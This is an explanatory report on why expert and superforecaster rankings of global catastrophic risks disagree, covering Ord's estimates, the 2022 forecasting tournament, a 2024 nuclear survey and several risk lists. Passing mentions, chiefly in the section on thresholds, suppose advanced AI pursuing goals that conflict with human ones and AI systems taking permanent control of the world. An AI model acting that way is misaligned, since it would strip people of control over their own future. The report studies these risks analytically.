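# Why expert rankings of global catastrophic risks disagree so widely

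## What the rankings say and how far apart they are

A global catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that would do very great harm worldwide, such as a nuclear war, a pandemic from an engineered pathogen or the loss of control over an advanced AI system. Over the past two decades, researchers, forecasting groups and international bodies have tried to rank these risks, usually by asking knowledgeable people how likely or how severe each one is. Their rankings differ a good deal. The World Academy of Art and Science, which has charted 37 reports and 11 books on multiple global risks, notes that the top risks change from one report to the next, leaving readers "somewhat at a loss" about what is most urgent.

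Two well-known sets of estimates rank engineered pandemics and nuclear war in opposite orders. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the coming century at about 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, which makes engineered pandemics about 30 times as likely to cause one. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions that resolve within a year or two. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 0.01% from engineered pathogens and 0.074% from nuclear war, which makes nuclear war about seven times as likely to cause extinction.

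Ord and the superforecasters estimated slightly different things. Extinction risk is the chance that humanity dies out, or nearly so, by a stated date; the superforecasters counted a world population below 5,000 as extinction. Existential risk also includes the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential, for instance through an irreversible collapse of civilisation. Ord estimated existential risk, and he looked ahead to 2120. Both differences should raise his figures for every threat, but to reverse the ranking they would have to raise his figure for pandemics far more than his figure for nuclear war. The superforecasters' seven-to-one ratio also combines numbers from two procedures. Rose Hadshar, in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, explains that the institute's funders worried about spreading dangerous information, so the question on engineered pathogens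 went into a one-off survey after the tournament.

Hadshar's comparison makes it possible to see where the two sets part company. The last column below is Ord's figure divided by the superforecasters'.

| Threat | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 (median) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 26 |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.01% | 330 |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 1.4 |
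| Natural pathogens | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 6 |
| Non-anthropogenic causes, such as asteroids | 0.01% | 0.0043% | 2 |
| All causes | about 17% | 1% | 17 |

The two sides hardly disagree on nuclear war. The reversal comes almost entirely from their pathogen estimates, which differ by a factor of more than 100. The gap on AI is smaller, though still large, and both sides rank AI highest. Ord and the superforecasters put AI, nuclear war and natural causes in the same order, but their ratios differ. Ord puts the risk from AI a hundred times above that from nuclear war, while the superforecasters put it about five times above. Hadshar therefore overstates their agreement in writing that they agree on the ratios.

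ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) points out in *Extinction of the human species*, a literature review, that Ord meant his numbers to show "the right order of magnitude, rather than a more precise probability". That margin easily covers the differences in the rows for nuclear war and natural causes, but not a factor of 330. Other scholars are also divided. Ord's total of one in six is close to the 19% chance of extinction before 2100 that Sandberg and Bostrom obtained in 2008 from a survey of specialists in global catastrophic risk, and in both cases most of the total comes from new technology. But Thorstad has criticised Ord's figures for climate change and engineered pandemics as too high, and Snyder-Beattie and Millett thought extinction from a biological weapon extremely unlikely, though they did not rule it out.

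### Five rankings side by side

Ord worked alone, from the literature and his own judgement. Most rankings come from elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities or rankings from people. The superforecasters' numbers come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 (hereafter the 2022 tournament). It also included domain experts, who were chosen for their knowledge of a particular threat, such as AI researchers asked about AI. Another common form of elicitation is the Delphi study, in which anonymous experts answer a survey in rounds, see one another's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. In a recent example, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts ranked only AI risks.

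Three rankings from 2026 cover a wider range of risks. For its yearly *Global Risks Report*, the World Economic Forum asks people in business, government, universities and civil society to rate the severity of a long list of risks. *Extreme weather events take the top spot on global risks in 2036* lists geoeconomic confrontation, misinformation and social polarisation as the top three risks for the next two years, with extreme weather fourth. Over ten years, extreme weather rises to first. According to an unsigned digest of the same report by Atelier Horizons, "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranks 30th over two years and fifth over ten.

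In October, a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* published a list of 17 threats to health in this century. It measured them by their avoidable burden, the healthy life that better policy could save (Dockrill, 2026, *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*). It set two apart as having "extinction potential": malicious use of AI, including to make biological weapons, and nuclear conflict followed by famine. Of the other 15, obesity had the largest avoidable burden.

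A month later, 30 authors published a horizon scan (a search for problems that have had little attention) in the journal *One Earth*. Cremades (2026), one of the authors, gives the order of its 15 issues. The integration of AI into nuclear weapons systems is first and weak state capacity is second, ahead of cascading failures in the world's food supply.

| Ranking | Respondents | What they ranked | Period | Place of AI |
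|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Ord himself | Causes of existential catastrophe, by probability | To 2120 | First, at 10% |
| 2022 tournament | 89 superforecasters and 80 experts | Causes of extinction, and of the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, by probability | To 2030, 2050 and 2100 | By 2100, superforecasters had it first for extinction and second to nuclear war for the lesser catastrophe |
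| World Economic Forum, 2026 | More than 1,300 experts from several sectors | Global risks of many kinds, by severity | Two years and ten years | 30th over two years, fifth over ten |
| *Lancet* Commission, October 2026 | The commission's own scientists, with models; outside forecasts for extinction | Threats to health, by avoidable health loss, with extinction threats apart | 2025 to 2100 | In the top group of two, with nuclear conflict |
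| *One Earth* scan, November 2026 | 30 authors | Emerging or neglected contributors to global catastrophe, by expert score | Issues on the horizon in 2024 | First, in nuclear weapons systems; five of the 15 issues centre on AI |

AI appears in every row, but the rows do not all describe the same danger, so this does not show a consensus that AI belongs near the top. Ord meant AI systems whose goals conflict with human ones. The *Lancet* Commission meant people who use AI to do harm, and the leading item in the *One Earth* scan could equally be listed under nuclear war.

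Two of the rows also share evidence. In *Is The World Ending?*, Anderson (2026) traced the *Lancet* Commission's odds of extinction from AI, 0.4% from superforecasters and 3% from AI specialists, to the 2022 tournament. Citing the commission and the tournament as independent sources that agree therefore counts one set of answers twice. The commission's odds are four years older than its report, and the *One Earth* paper's scan dates from 2024.

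### Three kinds of disagreement

These lists differ partly because the studies asked different questions. Respondents to the World Economic Forum ranked extreme weather first over ten years, while Ord concluded that the direct risk of human extinction from climate change is very low. Both can be right, because floods and droughts may well be the most severe thing to happen in the next decade without making extinction more likely. The effect of the question is even clearer within the Forum's survey, where AI ranks 30th over two years and fifth over ten. Natalia Kanem, who co-chairs the *Lancet* Commission, called its definition of a threat "deliberately inclusive", and Anderson quotes her explaining that this is why obesity and nuclear war are on the same list. It would be a mistake to compare that list with Ord's to decide which panel has the better judgement.

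Disagreement is harder to explain away when groups answer the same question. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and AI experts answered an identical question about extinction from AI by 2100. The median was 0.38% among the superforecasters and 3% among the experts, an eightfold gap that differences in wording can't account for.

A median also conceals disagreement within a group. Suppose that five forecasters answer 0.001%, 0.1%, 3%, 20% and 60%, and that five others all answer 3%. Both groups have the same median, but only the second group agrees. Real groups look more like the first. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a survey by Grace and colleagues of 2,778 published AI researchers, in which between 37.8% and 51.4%, depending on the framing of the question, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something equally bad. About half of the respondents were therefore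 on each side of 10%, which is more than three times the AI experts' median in the tournament. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%. Anderson compares this with the 3% that the tournament's AI experts gave for the whole period to 2100.

A long list of published estimates usually contains all of these kinds of disagreement. Hadshar's collection of estimates for extinction or existential catastrophe from AI includes 10% by 2120 (Ord), 5% by 2070 (Carlsmith), 1.9% by 2100 (the forecasting website Metaculus) and 0.0005% by 2120 (Fodor). The highest of these is 20,000 times the lowest. The gap comes partly from definitions and dates, which Hadshar warns are not uniform, and partly from real differences of opinion, but readers can't tell from the list alone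 how much comes from each.

### Order and level

People can also agree completely about which threat is worse and be far apart on how bad any of them is. Take two forecasters:

- Forecaster A: AI 10%, nuclear war 1%, asteroid impact 0.1%.
- Forecaster B: AI 0.1%, nuclear war 0.01%, asteroid impact 0.001%.

The two experts rank the threats identically, but their probabilities for every threat differ a hundredfold. They may therefore give the same answer to a foundation deciding which threat should get its next grant, but they will give different answers to a finance ministry deciding whether the whole subject deserves a large budget.

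In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters' and experts' estimates of the probability of extinction from AI differed by a factor of eight. But when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. Hadshar suggests that forecasters may have thought work on AI risk was underfunded at the margin, whatever the total risk. An allocation also depends on how much good the extra resources could do, so it is an imperfect guide to how people rank the risks.

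Two forecasters can also rank threats in opposite order while nearly agreeing on their probabilities. For example, one might give AI 1.1% and nuclear war 1.0%, and the other might give AI 1.0% and nuclear war 1.1%. A change of rank in a published list can therefore mean very little. The reversal between Ord and the superforecasters matters more because their estimates for one of the two threats differ 330-fold. The World Economic Forum and *One Earth* lists give scores or ranks but no probabilities of catastrophe, so readers cannot tell from them whether two neighbouring items are nearly tied or far apart.

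### Why nobody can check the probabilities

We can test a meteorologist's forecasts by checking whether it rained on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. No such record exists for human extinction. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, every estimate in the field faces at least one of three obstacles: some of the events are extremely rare, others would be unprecedented, and many scenarios involve several interacting dangers. Extinctions of other species are a limited guide because humans live almost everywhere and can respond to a threat once they understand it.

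Waiting will not settle much of the disagreement either. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction by 2100 a 10% chance and another gives it 0.4%. If humanity survives, the outcome would favour the second forecaster by a factor of only about 1.1, because the first had given survival a 90% chance and the second 99.6%. That is very weak evidence for settling a 25-fold disagreement. If extinction did occur, nobody would be left to compare the forecasts. Testing a claim of 1 in 1,000 per century by counting would require a record of many thousands of comparable centuries.

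Experts come closest to agreeing about natural hazards. Astronomers have tracked 95% of the asteroids more than a kilometre across, and Ord puts the chance that one of that size will strike in the coming century at 1 in 120,000. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the long survival of the genus *Homo* to argue that all natural causes together carry an extinction risk below 1 in 870,000 a year, or roughly 0.01% a century. Ord's and the superforecasters' estimates for natural causes are both below that limit. Baum objects that the record of early humans does not account for how easily a modern civilisation might break down. There is no record of comparable length for engineered pathogens and advanced AI, the two threats on which Ord and the superforecasters differ most.

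## The 2022 tournament: one question put to two groups

Comparisons between published rankings usually mix differences of opinion with differences of wording. The organisers of the 2022 tournament tried to remove the differences of wording by giving every participant the same definitions, dates and background material. They then tracked how the answers changed over four months of discussion. The organisers could not randomly assign people to be nuclear experts or superforecasters, so the tournament was not a true experiment, but it is the best controlled comparison in the field.

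*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is Luisa Rodriguez's podcast interview with the economist who led the study. Karger said earlier estimates of AI risk were hard to compare because people had in mind harms ranging from annoyance to human extinction. His team spent about six months on definitions, and the one for a catastrophe caused by AI filled three pages. In the results below, "catastrophe" means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" includes a fall in the human population to below 5,000.

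The tournament had four stages:

1. Each participant forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers.
2. The organisers formed teams of one kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts from all the fields. Team members discussed the questions and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts now worked together, and asked everyone to revise again.
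4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts, and its members made their last changes.

Participants had to explain their forecasts at every stage, and they wrote more than five million words. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had helped most, and the winners received cash prizes. Everyone answered the long-run questions about catastrophe and extinction. Because no one can check those outcomes for decades, the organisers also paid people to predict one another's answers to these questions. Each participant also got a random selection from 45 questions about nearer events, such as the cost of the largest AI training run in 2024.

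The final sample had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Of the experts, 32 worked on AI, 15 on long-run risks to humanity in general, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons and 9 on climate, so the expert figure for any single threat rests on few people. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and before most of the public had used a language model. The participants have not updated their numbers since.

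Uniform background material can also pull everyone towards the same number. The material on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of which were exactly 5%. The AI experts' first median was 6%, so the list may have influenced them. It is unlikely to have influenced the superforecasters much, since their first median was 0.5%.

### The medians for 2100

The table gives each group's final median. "Experts" means specialists in the threat named in that row, except in the rows for all causes and for natural causes, where it means experts from every field. The table omits engineered pathogens, which the organisers left to the later survey.

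| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 2 |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |
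| Extinction from non-anthropogenic causes | 0.0043% | 0.004% | 0.9 |

The rows for single threats do not add up to the totals because the organisers asked about total risk separately, and the medians for individual threats need not sum to the median for the total.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the two groups as furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. This comparison uses percentage points, and the gap on extinction is 2.6 points for AI and about half a point for nuclear weapons. As ratios, the gaps are almost the same, with the higher estimate 7.9 times the lower for AI and 7.4 times for nuclear weapons. Karger thinks either measure can be right. If someone multiplies each group's probability by the harm the disaster would cause, the results differ by the same ratio as the probabilities, whereas a government that wants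 to keep a risk below 5% needs to know whether it is now 2% or 12%.

In the last row of the table, experts and superforecasters have almost identical medians for asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes. This rules out the explanation that experts were just more alarmed about everything or worse at handling small numbers, since either would have made their estimate for natural causes several times higher too. Karger attributes the agreement to the geological and astronomical record, which gives everyone a starting frequency that nobody has for AI.

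Some participants were nevertheless generally pessimistic or optimistic. Those who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. These threats have little in common technically, so the pattern probably reflects something broader than knowledge of any one of them. Karger suggests that people may differ in how fragile they think the world is, or in how much they trust governments to respond to a danger in time.

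### What the groups disagreed about in a nuclear war

The nuclear questions came in three degrees of severity, which makes it possible to locate the disagreement more exactly. In its post on the nuclear results, the Forecasting Research Institute gives these medians for the period to 2030:

| Event by 2030 | Superforecasters | Nuclear experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nuclear weapon kills more than 1,000 people | 4% | 4.5% | 1.1 |
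| Nuclear weapons kill more than 10% of humanity | 0.5% | 1% | 2 |
| Nuclear weapons cause extinction | 0.001% | 0.02% | 20 |

Only four nuclear experts answered the first question, so the near-agreement there is weak evidence. Still, it is fairly clear that the groups had similar views on whether someone would use a nuclear weapon but very different views on whether anyone would survive.

The institute attributes this largely to nuclear winter, the theory that soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests worldwide. Some participants thought even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that a global war would. Nobody has been able to test the models, which are based partly on how volcanic eruptions affect the atmosphere, and some forecasters suspected that researchers who campaign for arms control had favoured frightening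 results. Participants who thought extinction very unlikely also argued that a war between great powers would mostly strike the Northern Hemisphere, and that people on remote Pacific islands or in the Arctic would probably survive.

The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 is 18% of their median for catastrophe from AI, and the AI experts' is 25% of theirs. For nuclear weapons, the shares are about 2% for the superforecasters and 7% for the experts. Dividing one median by another gives only a rough idea of what people thought would follow from a catastrophe. Still, most of the eightfold gap on AI extinction is already present in the estimates of catastrophe, while most of the sevenfold gap on nuclear extinction appears between catastrophe and extinction. Better climate models could therefore narrow the nuclear disagreement a good deal but do almost nothing to narrow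 the one about AI.

Specialists did not always give the highest estimates of risk, either. The median estimate for the chance of nuclear extinction by 2100 was 0.7% among general experts on long-run risk, 0.55% among nuclear specialists, and 0.19% among experts from other fields. All three groups put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at between 7% and 8%.

### AI and nuclear war change places

The superforecasters' ranking of the two threats depends on the date and on the severity, as the medians that Hadshar reports make plain.

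| Superforecasters' median | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |

The same 88 superforecasters gave all of the answers. They rated nuclear weapons ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030, but rated AI three times as likely as nuclear weapons to do so by 2050 and five times as likely by 2100. For catastrophe, they rated nuclear weapons the more likely cause at all three dates, although the gap shrinks from fiftyfold to less than twofold. Someone could quote four of these six comparisons to show that superforecasters worry more about nuclear war, or the other two to show that they worry more about AI.

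Specialists moved AI up the list sooner than superforecasters did. AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.02%, and nuclear experts gave the same figure for nuclear weapons. By 2050, the estimates are 1.1% for AI and 0.12% for nuclear weapons. For catastrophe, the estimate for nuclear weapons is higher by 2030 (1% against 0.35%), but the estimate for AI is higher by 2050 (5% against 3.4%). This comparison is less reliable than the superforecasters' because different people estimated each risk. If AI experts are more pessimistic by temperament than nuclear experts, AI will look worse for that reason alone.

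The gap between experts and superforecasters also changes with the date. The experts' median for extinction from AI was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100, but the gap in percentage points grew from 0.02 for 2030 to 2.6 for 2100. People most often quote the ratio for 2100, which is the smallest of the three. The larger ratios need some caution, because the superforecasters' median for 2030 is one in a million, and few people have any practice in telling that probability from one in ten million. In a parallel survey of the public, switching from percentages to odds with examples of rare events lowered the median risk of extinction by a factor of about a million.

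### Disagreement inside each group

The institute has published the individual forecasts, and they are much further apart than the medians. Superforecasters' highest estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 is roughly 100 billion times their lowest nonzero estimate. Six superforecasters answered exactly zero. Some of them may have thought extinction impossible, and others may have rounded down.

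A few eccentric answers can produce a range like that, so the next table cuts off the extremes. It pools all participants, leaves out the zeros and gives the interval containing the middle 90% of answers. The percentages are approximate because they come from converting yearly risks back into a total for the period to 2100.

| Extinction by 2100 from | 5th percentile | 95th percentile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
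| AI | 0.0001% | 37% | 390,000 |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.0007% | 4% | 5,600 |
| Non-anthropogenic causes | 0.000015% | 1% | 66,000 |
| Any cause | 0.001% | 49% | 49,000 |

Participants disagreed most about AI, even with the outliers removed, and least about nuclear weapons, where their estimates still differed by a factor of several thousand. Surprisingly, individuals disagreed more about natural causes than about nuclear war, even though the two groups' medians for natural risks were almost equal. Karger's point that a historical record brings people together holds for the medians but not for many individuals. Part of the spread on natural risks may come from people who considered them negligible and wrote down whatever small number came to mind.

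The AI experts agreed with one another slightly more than the superforecasters did about AI in 2100. Apart from two far lower estimates, the AI experts' answers were scattered fairly evenly between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty. Their answers for 2030 spanned about ten orders of magnitude. The general experts on long-run risk agreed the most, with estimates for AI in 2100 mostly within one or two orders of magnitude of each other, but they also disagreed widely about 2030. The superforecasters also disagreed more about the nearer date, most strongly for AI and more weakly for nuclear weapons.

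Forecasters disagreed more about the next eight years than about the next eight decades, which seems odd. One possible reason is that estimates cannot exceed 100% but can be arbitrarily close to zero. Once some members of a group give high estimates for 2100, others cannot go much higher. For 2030, a forecaster who thinks the danger is practically nil may write 0.01% or 0.0000001%.

Readers who go back to the raw forecasts may also come across higher medians for the nuclear experts, which put the probability of extinction at 0.075% by 2030, 1.2% by 2050 and 3% by 2100. The institute's medians, used throughout this report, are 0.02%, 0.12% and 0.55%. The higher figures for 2050 and 2100 almost match the AI experts' medians for AI, so someone may have read the wrong column. The institute's table also lists 13 nuclear experts, while the description of the sample gives 12.

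The margins of error reported with the medians don't show this spread. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one reader was surprised by the narrow 95% confidence intervals for total extinction risk by 2100. The top of the interval was only twice the bottom for superforecasters, three times for experts and five times for the general experts. Another reader replied that such an interval describes the group's median. It shows roughly how much the median would change if the organisers recruited another set of similar people. With 88 forecasters, the median can be quite stable while individual forecasts differ by a factor of many thousands.

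The eightfold gap between the two groups is small compared with the gaps within them, though it gets most of the attention. Two superforecasters picked at random can easily differ by more than eightfold on AI. Experts tend to give higher estimates than superforecasters, but knowing which group someone belongs to is a poor guide to their estimate.

### Four months of argument

On the questions where participants disagreed most at the start, they disagreed nearly as much after discussing them. According to Morris, who wrote about the project's next steps with the institute, the organisers had expected participants to learn from one another's arguments and end up with similar probabilities.

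In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger gave the median forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100. When participants forecast alone, the median was 0.5% among superforecasters and 6% among AI experts. By the end of the tournament, the medians were 0.38% and 3%. The gap fell by about half, from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the ratio fell only from 12 to about 8. Karger also found some convergence on AI extinction by 2050 and on total extinction risk, but large gaps remained there too.

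Both groups' medians fell, and the superforecasters ended slightly further from the experts' starting point than they had begun. If the groups had been persuading each other, the superforecasters' median should have risen as the experts' fell. The superforecasters may have persuaded the experts without being persuaded themselves. Or something outside the discussion may have lowered everybody's estimates. Karger mentions the news at the time, which might have reassured people that AI safety was getting more attention.

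He is also wary of the statistics. The convergence on AI is statistically significant (p < 0.05) only if each forecast counts as independent evidence, but team members had been reading each other's reasons for months. If one persuasive person moves ten teammates, a test that counts ten separate changes of mind will overstate the evidence.

Outside reviewers also asked for more statistics. The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public reviews of research, published two reviews of the institute's working paper, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) in July and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) in August. After a version of the paper had appeared in a journal, The Unjournal asked an AI model, Claude 4.5, to compare the versions with the evaluators' suggestions, and posted the results under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. According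 to the comparison, some of the changes seemed to reflect the evaluators' comments, but the authors had not adopted several major suggestions, including a request for further statistical metrics and inference. The Unjournal acknowledged that the evaluators or the model might be wrong, or the changes unwarranted, and invited the authors to respond.

More statistical inference would help most with the claims about change over time and about small groups of specialists. It would hardly change the main finding, because the two groups' final forecasts were 0.38% and 3%, and no plausible correction for forecasters working in teams would bring them into agreement.

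### Why so few people moved

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) offers a psychological explanation. Ideal reasoners who shared their evidence for four months would be expected to move towards each other, and the article describes it as puzzling that these participants did not, if they reasoned this way. The lasting disagreement is less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and did so more freely on questions about 2100, where a bad forecast would not soon embarrass them, than on questions about 2024.

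Two of their findings fit this account. People who believed strongly in AI risk made especially extreme long-range forecasts, but not short-range ones. They also overestimated how high other participants' long-range forecasts would be, as people tend to do when they take their own view for common sense. The first finding could also arise without bias, because someone who expects dangerous AI to arrive in the 2040s will give unremarkable answers about 2024 and alarming ones about 2100. Both findings concern the worried side, so they don't explain why the superforecasters, whose reputation rests on changing their minds when the evidence changes, moved so little.

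Participants who commented under the announcement gave more practical explanations. One recalled that by the time superforecasters and experts met in mixed teams, everyone had been taking part for months and the organisers no longer required people to post in the forum. This person thought other causes mattered more, including biases on both sides, and wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. Another had spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics, but feedback often took more than a week, and by then this participant had forgotten the details. The team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and the participant thought teams of three to five would have been more engaging.

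One participant also criticised the written format. They had often changed their opinions in conversation but could not remember ever doing so in a comment thread, where replies arrive hours or days later, and had wanted to set up calls. Karger accepts much of this. The organisers never put participants in a room together, set no minimum time for live discussion and did not steer pairs of opponents towards the point they disagreed on. Some of the exchanges he followed made no progress. An expert would cite Toby Ord's estimates, and a superforecaster would answer that these were only "one random philosopher's beliefs". In others, one person pointed out a fact the other had overlooked, and the other changed their forecast.

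A commenter in the same discussion puts the dropout rates at 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. Dropout leaves fewer people to persuade or be persuaded. It can also look like persuasion, because a group's median will fall if its most worried members leave, even when nobody has changed their mind. Some of the experts' drop from 6% to 3% could have happened this way, unless the first and last medians cover the same people.

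Fatigue and awkward software surely made the debate worse, but they do not explain the result very well. If lack of effort had been the main obstacle, the most active participants should have converged, but the Forecasting Research Institute reports that few of them changed their minds. Neither group had a visibly better record that the other should have deferred to. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

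The organisers then tried a more tightly managed debate. Morris describes a plan in which each side would have to show that it understood an argument before rebutting it, and both would agree in advance which nearer-term events should change their minds. In a follow-up project on AI, the institute brought together 22 people from opposite ends of the range. The worried group initially put the risk by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and Karger judged that by the end they largely understood each other's arguments, but the two sides barely moved. They were probably harder to persuade than the average tournament participant because the organisers had picked them for their disagreement, but Karger sees no sign that 1,000 hours would have brought them together.

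## How much harm counts, and by what date

Everyone in the 2022 tournament worked with the same thresholds and dates. Other surveys use different ones, which changes how likely each threat looks and sometimes which one ranks first. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), an older and much more casual survey, shows the effect of changing the threshold. Participants at a conference in Oxford gave their best guesses of the chance that, before 2100, each of eight threats would kill at least a million people, at least a billion, or everyone. The table gives their medians. "Nanotech weapons" are hypothetical weapons built by machines that would assemble matter molecule by molecule.

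| Threat | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction | First figure divided by last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% | 25 |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 1,200 |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 15 |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | 30 |
| Nanotech weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | 5 |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% | 500 |
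| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 2 |
| Biggest nanotech accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 10 |

At a million deaths, natural pandemics rank second and AI seventh. For extinction, AI ties for first with nanotech weapons, and natural pandemics drop to seventh. By these medians, a natural pandemic is six times as likely as AI to kill a million people, equally likely to kill a billion, and one-hundredth as likely to kill everyone. Someone who saw only one column could report that the respondents feared pandemics more than AI, less than AI, or equally.

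For natural pandemics, the median estimate drops twelvefold between a million deaths and a billion, then a hundredfold between a billion and extinction. For AI, the median is the same for a billion deaths as for extinction. Respondents may have thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would go on to kill the rest, or they may not have distinguished between the two outcomes.

The steep fall for natural pandemics is at least roughly in line with history. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that teams in the 2022 tournament estimated how often a pathogen had killed more than 1% of humanity (about 80 million people today) within five years. Their most common answer was 0.3% to 0.35% a year, or 20% to 24% by 2100, which lies between the 2008 medians for a million deaths and for a billion. Most forecasters then gave a probability below the historical rate, citing vaccines, antibiotics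 and better public health.

Sandberg and Bostrom advise taking the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. They also asked about total deaths from all wars but only about deaths from the single biggest pandemic, which makes it easier for wars to reach the lower death thresholds. Dozens of small wars can together kill a million people. This matters much less for extinction, which can only happen once.

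### Thresholds in current use

More recent studies have used very different thresholds. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked about nuclear weapons killing more than 10 million people. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study of 272 AI experts, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) called a million deaths catastrophic, along with several kinds of harm that need not kill anyone.

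| Study | What counts | Deaths needed, at today's population |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi study of AI risks | More than a million deaths, $100 billion lost, or comparable intangible harm | 1 million, or none |
| 2024 nuclear survey | More than 10 million deaths within five years | 10 million |
| 2022 tournament, catastrophe | More than 10% of humanity dead within five years | About 800 million |
| 2022 tournament, extinction | Fewer than 5,000 people left | Nearly 8 billion |
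| Ord, existential catastrophe | Extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential | Possibly none |

Existential risk can't be placed on a scale of deaths. If AI systems took permanent control of the world and left most people alive, Ord could count that as an existential catastrophe, but it would meet neither of the tournament's definitions. A war that killed a billion people would meet one of those definitions, but Ord wouldn't count it as existential if the survivors rebuilt.

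For thresholds that do form a scale, a lower one should get a higher probability, because every event that passes the higher threshold also passes the lower one. The Forecasting Research Institute lists published estimates for biological threats that don't follow this order. Metaculus forecasters gave a 0.17% chance that more than 95% of humanity would die by 2100, which would still leave about 400 million people. The tournament's biology experts, of whom only seven answered, gave a 1% chance that the population would fall below 5,000. That is about six times the Metaculus probability, for a far more extreme event. Pamlin and Armstrong, whose 2015 estimate covers permanent collapse as well as extinction, gave 0.01%. In these cases, the forecasters' differences of opinion outweigh the effect of their different definitions and work in the opposite direction.

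### The 2024 nuclear survey

Williams and colleagues ran their survey for the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network to assess the risk of another nuclear catastrophe by 2045, a hundred years after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Their main question was how likely it was that, by then, incidents involving nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period.

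The organisers emailed 514 specialists and also advertised through professional bodies. Experts needed five years of relevant experience, or two years and a relevant graduate degree. In the spring of 2024, 110 experts and 41 superforecasters completed the first questionnaire. That summer, 148 of them completed a second one, on policy. The median participant spent nine hours on the two questionnaires. Members of the public answered a shorter version.

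| Group | Respondents | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 110 | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| Public | 401 | 10% | 1% to 35% |

Participants who gave high estimates cited tension between nuclear powers, the spread of weapons to new states and the decline of arms control. Those who gave low estimates cited the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945 and the strength of deterrence. Some also argued that killing 10 million people would take an extensive nuclear exchange aimed at major cities. Yet the two groups didn't differ significantly when the organisers asked directly about deterrence, retaliation, disarmament and nuclear energy. The survey had only 41 superforecasters and could have missed a modest difference, but there is no sign that the fivefold gap comes from opposed schools of thought about nuclear weapons.

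Participants also estimated how likely various events were by 2030, and how each would change their forecast. Both groups said that fighting between Russia and the United States with more than 500 deaths in a year would roughly triple the risk, but the experts gave such fighting a 5% chance and the superforecasters 1.8%. The groups were closer on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan (25% for experts, 19% for superforecasters), and the superforecasters gave the higher chance of Iran acquiring a nuclear weapon (30% against 25%). An accidental detonation would leave the median forecast unchanged in both groups. About 15% of participants would lower theirs, reasoning that an accident might frighten governments into taking more care.

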